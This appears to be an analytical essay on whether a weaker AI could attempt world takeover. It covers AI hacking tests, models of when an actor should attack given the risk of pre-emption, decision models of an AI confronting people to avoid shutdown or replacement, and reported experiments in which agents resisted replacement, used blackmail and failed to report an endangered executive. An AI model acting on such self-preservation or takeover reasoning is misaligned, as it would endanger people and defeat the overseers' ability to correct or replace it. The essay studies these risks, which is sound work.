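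There are two good replies to this. An AI that understood its own weaknesses could avoid plans that required skills it was bad at, just as a person who can't do a backflip can choose a plan without one. And a generally intelligent AI could learn what it needed for an unfamiliar field, as capable people do, without its developers training it for that field. So even if the two thresholds are far apart in ability, an AI might get from one to the other in only a few months.

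The replies work much better for a general AI than for a narrow one. Recognising a gap in one's knowledge, filling it and revising a plan are general abilities. An AI that was superhuman at hacking but poor at all of these would struggle as soon as its opponents did something unexpected. The minimum viable takeover AI probably can't be bad at planning or learning, though it may be bad at many other things.

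### Damage and domination

Sotala chose the three candidates because they could do major damage, but an actor can do that without coming close to ruling the world. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks has to succeed only once, while a ruler has to keep people obedient year after year as they look for ways to resist. Engineers, for example, can disconnect their networks and rebuild them, and the attacker then has to break in again.

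An actor can turn destructive power into control through blackmail. If it could release a terrible disease, it might demand obedience in return for not doing so. Blackmail works only if the victims believe the threat, can't remove it, and can't answer it with an equally terrible threat, as countries with nuclear weapons can.

Damage and domination differ less for an AI that has no use for people, because it wouldn't need to govern anyone. It would mainly have to destroy humanity's ability to resist. But it would first need machines to keep it supplied with electricity and parts, and building those requires much more than one ability.

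Two of Sotala's four example scenarios rely on crucial capabilities. In one, many flawed AIs escape and do catastrophic damage before people contain them, so they gain only a major strategic advantage. In the other, Google follows the recommendations of an AI that is officially only its strategic adviser. The advice is so good that Google becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the AI secretly sabotages other AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, with the AI effectively in control.

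The adviser may have only a few exceptional abilities, but it gets a decisive strategic advantage because Google provides the money, staff, computers and legal standing it lacks. Sotala lists several reasons people might give an AI this kind of freedom, including profit, competitive pressure, ethical beliefs and confidence that the AI is safe. They could also give it this freedom in practice without ever deciding to, because if the AI's advice had never been wrong, an employee who went against it would risk their job.

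The scenario is a reasonable account of how a narrow AI could dominate, but it weakens the case that a less capable actor could win, because Google starts with enormous resources. A brilliant strategist working for a small business would be unlikely to get as far.

### What AI could do to computer networks in 2026

Researchers now have good measurements of AI's ability to hack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

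Eight months later, two OpenAI models beat a far harder test, Zero Energy. The technology journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated network with a security company's help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier tests, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find.

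GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both models worked somewhat like researchers, testing their own ideas and writing or fixing the software they needed. According to the institute, no model had done this in its previous tests.

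This is some evidence against the view that AI will fail unless someone has prepared the way for it. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A real target might have staff who would notice the intrusion and stop it, and a failed attempt might put every other target on alert.

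OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. According to Constantin, the institute thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

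Even so, the models have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that included attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that cybersecurity experts expect established precautions to keep AI hacking largely under control. That article came out in September, before the Zero Energy results, though those results, from a hardened network with no defenders on duty, test only some of those precautions.

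These results show that AI can now break into a well-protected company network for less than the price of a cheap laptop, so an actor with this ability could attack many targets at once. But none of them comes close to showing that hacking alone could give an actor a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, an attacker would have to defeat armed forces and intelligence agencies that were fighting back, and keep them defeated after they had replaced their equipment.

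### Does the best AI also hack best?

If hacking proved decisive, a less capable actor could win with it only by being better at hacking than its overall rank suggests. The evidence is mixed on how often less capable actors have such an advantage and how long it lasts.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen hacking tests into an index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from three to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well an AI can exploit a flaw, but an attacker also needs to find one.

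Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. They were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free access to Anthropic's models, so better ability may not explain the whole increase. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already used several other AI tools on its code. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Hacking therefore involves several abilities, and a model can be well ahead in one and only slightly ahead in another.

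Competitors also caught up quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a simulated attack on a company. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was still considerably better at exploiting flaws, and that some people missed this because they looked at an early version of it or at tests too easy to separate the two models. But by December, OpenAI had models that could beat Zero Energy.

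The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were also only 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking in 2025, and closer in later tests. The institute warned that this might not continue, because the later tests didn't show whether open-weight models could match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model, scored 85.7%, so removing the material moved Moonshot's model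 from above DeepSeek's to below it on this test.

The released model is still very good at other things. It scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Moonshot says it is still worse at hacking than the best closed models, which probably include Astra. Models can therefore rank differently on different abilities, and a developer can change the ranking on purpose.

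But the same experiment suggests that the two orders can't differ by much for long. Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks, while K3.1 Pro solved 81% without the cyberattack material. Moonshot's Kimi team trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of different kinds of task and reported gains in all of them, so most of the improvement in hacking probably came from general training. This fits the AI Security Institute's view, as The Decoder describes it, that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

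Some people who think the bar for takeover is high propose leaving AI ignorant of a few dangerous subjects, since it could do most useful work without them. Judging by the experiment, this seems to reduce hacking ability only modestly, because an AI that programs well can work out much of what the missing material would have taught it.

A small laboratory that specialised in hacking would have trouble staying ahead of a much stronger general AI. A lead in biological attack may be easier to keep, because such attacks depend partly on practical laboratory work that an AI can't learn by becoming a better programmer.

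### When two laboratories make the same kind of discovery

A narrow advantage is worth most when only one actor has it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. Both had promptly told the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics.

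The discoveries came close enough together to suggest that neither company could have counted on being alone for long. Laboratories with models of similar strength will tend to find similar things when they search in the same place, and the two companies noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones. Anyone who finds such a weakness should probably assume that someone else already has or soon will.

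However, the case is weaker evidence than it seems. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so the discoveries could have been days or months apart, and the companies may not have found the same weaknesses. The public is also much more likely to hear about finders who chose to share, because an actor that meant to exploit a discovery like this would keep quiet about it.

Rivals who find a weakness are also still exposed to it until they fix it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this means a rival may need much longer to prepare its defence than to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems. They don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027, though their most critical systems will be ready sooner. If the first finder of a weakness lost its monopoly after a month, its attacks could still work for many more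 months. But the second finder could also attack during that time, and the first would be vulnerable too unless it had already protected itself.

The switch to post-quantum cryptography protects against all of these weaknesses, whoever found them. Once its targets completed the switch, an actor that was ahead only because it could exploit these weaknesses would lose its whole advantage, while an actor with a broad advantage would lose one of its many tools.

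## When does it pay a weaker actor to move first?

An actor that is ahead only because it can exploit some weakness has to act before its targets fix that weakness. Rivals can also give an actor a reason to move early. An AI without rivals could prepare until it was almost certain to win, but the two AIs in Sotala's example might attack at poor odds because each fears that the other will act first.

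Sotala's scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs", in which many flawed AIs escape and do catastrophic damage, depends on similar reasoning. Many of these AIs suspect that some other prototype might be more capable. They turn on humanity, although they will probably fail, because they think cooperating would give them even less chance of achieving their goals.

Sotala suggests that an AI might only want more freedom to act, so that it could defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. This takes less capability than ruling the world, so the AI could try it earlier, though people might find it hard to tell such an attempt from the start of a takeover.

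### The best moment to act

An illustration with invented numbers shows how low an actor's chance of success could be at the point when it should attack. In this example, an actor that attacks after preparing for t years has a 1 − e^(−t/T) chance of success, where a larger T means that preparation improves the odds more slowly. The chance is 63% after T years and 86% after 2T years. A rival pre-empts the actor at a constant rate of h per year, so the chance that the actor still gets to attack after t years is e^(−ht). The actor's overall chance of winning is the product of these two chances.

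Suppose an attack now would succeed with probability P. Waiting raises P at a rate of (1 − P)/T per year, but the actor also risks losing its chance to attack, at a rate of h per year, which lowers its expected chance of success by hP per year. It should wait while the gain is larger than the loss and attack when the two are equal, at P = 1/(1 + hT).

If T is two years, the results are:

| Rate of pre-emption per year (h) | Best time to attack | Chance that the attack succeeds | Overall chance of winning |
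|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 years | 67% | 38% |
| 1 | 10 months | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 3 months | 11% | 4% |

An actor in the second row could wait 2.2 years for the 67% chance of winning shown in the first row, but it would have only an 11% chance of lasting that long. Waiting would lower its overall chance of winning from 15% to 7%.

Weakness alone is no reason to move first. A weaker actor's chance of success rises more slowly, so it has a larger T. It should therefore attack at worse odds than a stronger actor, but if both face the same danger from rivals, it should also attack later. At h = 0.25, an actor with a T of one year should attack after 1.6 years, when its chance of success is 80%. An actor with a T of four years should attack after 2.8 years, when its chance is 50%.

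For moving first to pay, the weaker actor must also face a closer deadline. If it faces an h of 1 while the stronger actor faces 0.25, it should attack after about 11 months, when its chance of success is 20%. The stronger actor would then have a 59% chance, but it is waiting until that reaches 80%. This difference in deadlines is plausible, because the weaker actor's rivals are closer to being ready than the stronger actor's.

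The results also depend on the assumption that preparation helps most at the start. Suppose instead that the chance of success starts at 1% and doubles every year. If h is 0.25, the actor should wait more than six years, until success is certain. If h is 1, waiting only lowers its overall chance of success, so it should attack at once, with a 1% chance. The best choice changes when h is about 0.69, where the danger of pre-emption cancels the growth in the chance of success. Two similar actors could therefore behave very differently, one preparing quietly for years and the other attacking immediately.

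### The cost of failure and uncertainty about rivals

In the illustration, a failed attack is no worse than pre-emption by a rival, and the actor has no acceptable way to lose. Suppose instead that domination is worth 100 to an actor, a failed attack is worth nothing, and living under a rival's rule is worth 40. An attack with a 33% chance of success is worth only 33, so the actor should accept the rival's rule. The company with the second-best AI might well be in this position, since it could still be very rich.

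An actor that expects to lose everything if its rival wins has much less to fear from a failed attack. Actors with the least to lose are therefore the most likely to take the risk. An AI could be one of them if its rival would disregard its goals after winning.

Actors also have to guess how close their rivals are to acting. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries may disagree about which is ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already broken into its computers. Both could then go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

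An actor that overestimates the danger from its rivals will act too early. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell no one, but when war broke out he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. His disclosure started the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

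### An AI that expects people to switch it off

An AI may also run out of time because people switch it off. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a self-interested AI would seize control rather than cooperate. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

In Saklakov's model, time passes in steps, and the AI receives a reward r at each step while it is running. At every step, people shut it down with probability p. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI cares about the future, since it values a reward one step later at γ times as much as the same reward now. If it cooperates for as long as people let it run, its expected total reward is

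r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The AI can instead confront people at the first step. It then pays a one-off cost C, but from the next step onwards it receives its reward forever, with no danger of shutdown. This is worth

−C + γr / (1 − γ).

The AI gains by confronting people if it expects more reward from confrontation than from cooperation. With r set to 1, an AI with a γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step can expect 50.25 from cooperation and 99 − C from confrontation, where C is the reward it loses by confronting people. It should therefore confront them if C is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With a γ of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it should do so only if C is below 3.74. An AI with a γ of 0.5 and a 50% risk should cooperate even if it loses nothing by confronting people, because it gives so little weight to later rewards.

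Saklakov describes a 1% risk of shutdown per step as modest, but over 100 steps it compounds to 63%. How much reason this gives the AI to hurry depends on whether a step is a day or a year.

In the second part of the model, people can respond to the AI's incentives by either trusting it or shutting it down first. If the AI would gain by confronting them, and both sides know this, people do best to shut it down first, and there is no stable peace. Peace is possible if the AI would lose by confronting them. Saklakov also rules out a stable peace when the AI would neither gain nor lose. That seems too strong, because neither side would then benefit from breaking the peace.

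Saklakov argues that checking a complex AI's incentives could be too hard in practice. If so, people may not know which case they are in and might shut down an AI that would have cooperated. An AI that expected this would face a higher p, which would give it more reason to confront people.

The model assumes that the AI doesn't mind seizing control. Saklakov supports this assumption with a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that in many environments the best policy for almost any reward function avoids shutdown. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, so we can't infer from the theorem how likely a trained AI is to have goals that favor avoiding shutdown. The result for AIs that do mind seizing control is close to true by definition, because Saklakov represents their values as an enormous penalty for confrontation.

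Confrontation also always succeeds in the model, so an AI has no reason to prepare and should confront people immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting improved the AI's chances. A weaker actor can't count on success, but a chance of failure is easy to add to the model. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, confrontation carries no penalty of its own, and an AI that fails gets no more reward. If the AI's risk of shutdown is 1% per step, it needs a 51% chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile. The chance it needs falls to 9% at a 10% risk and 2% at a 50% risk.

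### Replacement by a successor

Even if fear never led a developer to shut down an AI, the developer might replace it with a better one within months. If the successor had different goals, replacement could be treated the same way as shutdown in Saklakov's model, with p as the chance of replacement at each step.

*A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI that has just finished training. It has goals and can write large programs from a plain description, but it has no quick and reliable way to dominate the world. It knows its developer will soon train it into a version that may have different goals. It also expects a competitor to train another AI, and it can't rule out that someone already has. The essay concludes that this AI would probably do best to attempt a takeover, even if the attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

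Another essay, *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, argues that the danger depends on whether an AI can pass on its goals. An AI that can't has as much to fear from a stronger successor as people do, so it may make desperate attempts to stop one. If an AI can pass on its goals, it has every reason to help build the successor. The desperate attempts would come from AIs that can cause trouble but can't yet control what their successors want. These attempts needn't be violent; a model might, for example, urge all its users to ask their politicians to block the next version.

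The successor could also share some of the AI's goals. The AI with a γ of 0.99 and a 10% risk at each step needed a 9% chance of success. If its successor would bring about half of what it wants, but people would remove those goals from the successor after a failed takeover, the AI needs a 55% chance, because waiting is now worth far more to it. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* says this is bad for people if the shared goals are harmful, since the AI may keep quiet and leave the attempt to a stronger successor.

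Some experimental evidence suggests that AIs may resist replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises tests in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents jobs in a simulated company. The agents might discover that an AI with different goals was about to replace them, or that the company was changing its strategy. In many cases they acted against the company to defend their original goal, sometimes using blackmail. In one scenario, which Lynch and colleagues called highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room that was losing oxygen, and the agent often failed to report it.

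These tests suggest that an AI can try to prevent its own replacement without being told to. But the situations were contrived, and blackmailing one executive takes far less planning than a takeover. The agents also acted within a single job, whereas a takeover would probably require an AI to pursue the same goal across many separate conversations. An AI whose goals changed from one conversation to the next would have little reason to care about its successor's goals. For a similar reason, one reader of *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* doubted that assistants like today's, which are trained to complete the task in front of them, would refuse to help with a better version.

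### An AI that wrongly thinks it can win

The AIs in these examples judge their chances correctly, but real ones might not. If progress continues at about its present pace, with many developers close to the frontier, their AIs will probably differ in how well they judge their own abilities. Before any of them can take over the world, one may wrongly believe that it can, and the fear that another will try first gives it a reason to act on that belief.

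An AI could judge some of its abilities much more easily than others. It could learn how good it was at influencing public opinion by trying many messages and seeing which worked. It couldn't practise fighting a world war in the same way, so it would have to rely on untested theories. For example, it might expect to build a powerful new weapon and discover too late that it couldn't.

Training might prevent many of these mistakes. An AI that overrated its ability to pick shares would lose money, and its developers would correct or replace it. But such corrections should help most with tasks that an AI performs often, and a takeover isn't one of them. A very capable AI might also judge poor odds correctly and attack anyway.

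Even if such mistakes are rare, somebody is likely to make one when enough actors have the chance. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each has a 10% chance of error, this probability is 41% with five actors and over 99% with 50.

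The five errors might not be independent. AIs trained on similar data by similar methods could all make the same mistake for the same reason. If either all five made it or none did, the chance that any of them made it would stay at 10%, but all five might then attack at about the same time.

The unilateralist's curse strictly concerns actors who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. It could apply to a government or an AI that sincerely thought the world would be better off under its rule. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish it from the winner's curse, which affects self-interested actors. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Rivals for world domination are more like these bidders, and the first to attack may be the one that has most overestimated its chances.

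Sensible bidders guard against overpaying by bidding less than they think the item is worth, because winning would mean everyone else valued it less. An AI could reason similarly that if several stronger AIs have decided not to attack, its own optimism is probably a mistake. But the stronger AIs might be holding back because they expect better odds later or don't want to rule the world. Too much caution is also more dangerous for an AI, which may lose everything to a rival, than for a bidder, who only misses a purchase.

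### Why a stronger actor may hold back

A weaker actor can move first only if no stronger actor has already used its ability to dominate the world. Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use such an advantage, but doubts that most of these reasons would hold back an AI.

People's ambitions are usually limited. Few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. An AI might value every additional resource as much as the last, and so be much more willing to gamble. A reader of Grace's notes on Bostrom's chapter applied this to the United States in 1945, suggesting that it would have refused a plan equally likely to bring it world supremacy or destruction. An AI that had no aversion to risk and wanted resources far beyond Earth might accept such a plan.

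People may also refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or be satisfied with what they have. They have reason to be wary of an unprecedented, irreversible step, since even successful revolutions often disappoint their leaders. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might see the consequences more clearly and so hesitate less.

Conspirators also have to worry about each other. Bostrom imagines 100 people, of whom 60 could seize power and exclude the rest. Of those 60, 35 could then exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the remaining 15. Anyone who foresees these later exclusions has a reason to keep the existing rules.

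Bostrom thought a single unified AI would avoid this problem. But an AI may run as thousands of copies, and *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* points out that they might not share a lasting goal. Their aims could depend mostly on what each user asked for, and people could then use some copies to guard against others. Organising a takeover might be as hard for such an AI as for a group of people.

The final reason is the harm conquest would cause. Even while only the United States had nuclear weapons, trying to conquer the world would have killed enormous numbers of people. Bostrom notes that a sufficiently superior technology would make conquest much less destructive. A country that could safely disarm every other at the press of a button, without deaths or damage, would be far more tempted to try.

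Serious downsides to seizing an advantage should discourage a weaker actor even more than a stronger one, because the weaker actor could not win without fighting. It is therefore likely to move first only if it is much more ambitious or ruthless than the stronger actor, or if it is about to lose its chance.

### Deals instead of attacks

An AI that wants something could ask for it, trade for it, or offer to work in exchange for some say over its future, instead of trying to conquer the world. Since a conflict would harm both sides, there will often be a deal that both prefer to fighting.

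Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100. The AI would have a 30% chance of winning a conflict, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The AI could then expect 20 from a conflict and humanity could expect 60. Both would do better with any peaceful deal that gave the AI between 20 and 40 and humanity the rest. An AI with modest goals might be satisfied with much less.

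This bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about the AI's chances. If the AI thinks it would win 80% of the time, it will demand at least 70, while people who put its chance at 30% will offer no more than 40. Better measurements of AI could therefore help prevent a conflict if both sides believed them.

A deal can also fail because one side is losing power. Suppose people promise an AI a share of 30, but a stronger successor will cut the AI's chance of winning a conflict to 5% next year. People could then break their promise safely, because fighting would no longer be worthwhile for the AI. If the AI expects this, it may prefer to fight now. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have considered uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power a cause of war.

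Such a deal would hold only if people gave the AI something that a future government or company couldn't easily take back. Saklakov suggests jointly monitored off-switches as one way to reduce the danger of shutdown. These switches might reassure an AI that no single faction could switch it off, but a successor could still replace it. People would also need to remain able to stop an AI that broke the deal.

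### The first to try and the first to succeed

In the first illustration, the weaker actor attacks after 11 months with a 20% chance of success, and the stronger actor plans to attack after 1.6 years with an 80% chance. If the stronger actor carries out its plan whenever the weaker one fails, the weaker actor is the first to succeed in 20% of cases and the stronger actor in 64%. Neither succeeds in the remaining 16%.

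A failed attack would also warn everyone else. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* compares even a peaceful attempt by one model to block its successor to a fire alarm, since it would show that current AI feared future AI. After a violent attempt, governments might restrict AI, fix the flaws the attacker used and watch other models much more closely. The takeover threshold would then rise for everyone. But even if this halved the stronger actor's chance of success, the stronger actor would still be first to succeed in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for the weaker one.

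The balance changes if there are many weak actors. Suppose ten AIs attack one after another, each with a 5% chance of success. If nobody learns from the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If each failure leads people to improve their defences enough to halve the next attacker's chance, the overall chance is just under 10%.

People might not learn quickly from an attack, and it could leave them weaker. Sotala warns that a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and make it harder for countries to coordinate and plan ahead, so that the next AI to escape control does even more damage. A more patient AI could also learn from a failed attack which defences had held.

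## Can wider use and more resources beat better AI?

A weaker actor could try to get more out of its AI than its rival gets out of a better one, rather than gamble on an early attack. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), written by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, describes what an actor must do to win with AI. It must develop the AI, put it to use, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and have a plan for turning that advantage into victory over an opponent who is trying to prevent it. If any of these steps fails, even the actor with the best AI may not win.

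The report covers eight types of competitive advantage, among them better information, moving first, having more equipment and having more options. Any of these can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. For example, an army with perfect supply plans gains little from them if it has too few lorries. According to CSET, AI will probably bring some decisive advantages, but they will be limited in number because opponents find countermeasures, bottlenecks outside AI get in the way, and one side's AI may be only slightly better, and only briefly.

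*Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) uses a simple game to illustrate how small an advantage a powerful new option can give. One player gets an extra move, Dynamite, which beats Rock and Paper and loses only to Scissors. The other player has only the usual three moves. If both play as well as possible, the player with Dynamite wins only 55.6% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. The opponent responds to Dynamite by playing Scissors four times in nine instead of three times in nine, and the player with Dynamite exploits this by playing Rock more often. That player uses Dynamite no more often than any move in the original game.

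A less powerful new move can even be better. In a seven-move version of the game, both players get a new move. The first player's beats three of the opponent's moves, and the second player's beats only two. The second player can still come out ahead if its new move beats the first player's only defence against the move that defeats the first player's Dynamite.

These results assume that something beats Dynamite. If nothing did and only one player had it, that player would win every round, which is roughly a decisive strategic advantage in this game. The results also assume that the opponent knows about the new move and survives long enough to respond, which might not be true of a country after a surprise attack.

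An actor also needs a theory of victory, an account of how its advantage will lead to the result it wants. CSET describes six kinds, including cooperation, in which everyone gains; dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will; and denial, which stops an opponent from achieving its goals. The United States has mostly pursued dominance in AI, along with denial through export controls. Denial usually takes less power than dominance, so a country with second-best AI may be able to keep its independence even if it can't rule anyone else.

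### More than one race

Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the United States and China are competing in at least five AI races. The two countries are racing to invent better AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to use it throughout their economies, and to supply the technology that other countries' AI runs on. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both would be better off avoiding.

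Kahl and Mitre think the United States may narrowly lead in inventing AI but is weaker in the other races. Its military buys new technology slowly, while China requires civilian and military organisations to share theirs. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. As the best models become easier to obtain, Kahl and Mitre expect whoever uses the technology most effectively to win.

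According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, new ideas in AI spread through publications, open models and researchers who move abroad, so rivals can copy an advance within months or even weeks. The advantage then goes to whoever has the computers, skilled people and organisation to build on the idea and put it into service fastest.

Some of these resources favour the United States and others favour China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Chan (2026) reported that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while the Chinese company Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. But China added more than 540 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2025, and over four years it built as much as the whole American grid. It also has the factories and suppliers to make robots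 in large numbers. Chan thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and reaching AGI first mattered. Chinese policymakers are more interested in making AI efficient, getting people to adopt it and building it into physical products.

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, describes this as an attempt to dominate through adoption rather than by having the most powerful model. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

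Downloads are a poor measure of power. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, but when a model runs on someone else's computers, Alibaba can't easily charge for it, learn from how people use it, or switch it off. China may gain some goodwill and influence over technical standards, but it gains much less that would help it dominate anyone.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this would sometimes prove unworkable. The AI would have to do valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. The report identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, more influence over the information people see around the world, new military capabilities, loss of control over the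 AI, and the political effects of its arrival. Either of the last two could weaken the country that built AGI first.

CNAS also divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. In the first, both countries pursue AGI. In the second, one comes close, in the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. Better AI should matter most in the third phase, so the leader needs that phase to last long enough to make use of its AI. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. Doing so would shorten the third phase.

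The quality of AI still matters. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that the Pentagon's most advanced systems rely on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and expects it to have a strategic advantage for as long as those companies lead. Elbaum calls access to such models necessary but not sufficient for an edge in operations. But "necessary" may be too strong, since an army that used slightly worse models much more widely might do just as well. Working out how much wider use can make up for worse AI requires a model of that tradeoff.

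### How an economic lead can widen by itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can't catch up. The model tracks three gaps between them: x in the quality of their AI, z in how widely they deploy it, and h in the hardware available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.5 means the leader has 65% more, and 1 means it has 2.7 times as much. A negative gap means the leader is behind in that respect.

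The gaps change each year at these rates:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(0, z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + λh·h + μ·y

In the first equation, φ is a temporary head start in developing AI. The term λx·x describes how a lead in quality affects its own growth. If λx is negative, ideas spread and the follower catches up; at −0.14, for instance, a lead halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The last term represents learning from use, since running AI at scale produces data and experience that help improve it. The equation takes the smaller of z and h because a country can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run.

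The second equation works similarly. ξ is a temporary head start, and λz is always negative because the follower adopts AI too. ρ measures how much better AI increases use, and τ measures how much a hardware shortage limits deployment. In the third equation, ψ is a head start in hardware, λh is how fast a hardware lead shrinks, and μ measures how much the leader's extra income helps it build more hardware. The income gap, y, equals x + z if hardware is plentiful, investment adjusts quickly, and capital costs the same on both sides.

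Suppose that the head starts have run out, hardware is plentiful, and λx and λz are both negative. A quality lead of x can then support a deployment lead of ρx/|λz|, the level at which the effect of better AI balances the follower's catching up. This deployment lead adds βρx/|λz| a year to the quality lead, while the spread of ideas takes away |λx|x. The quality lead grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which is the case when

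βρ > λxλz.

Sytsma calls this feedback the development flywheel, because use improves the AI and better AI brings more use. The flywheel doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Each lead would shrink if it were the only one, as in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, but together they can grow.

Another feedback loop can take over when hardware is scarce. The leader spends some of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI on it, learns from that and earns more. If investment adjusts quickly and leads in quality and hardware would otherwise shrink, this loop outweighs the shrinkage when βμ > λx(λh + μ). A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because a poorer follower can't afford to build as much.

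### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. These are the main ones:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a lead in AI quality shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a lead in deployment shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
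| λh | How fast a lead in hardware shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
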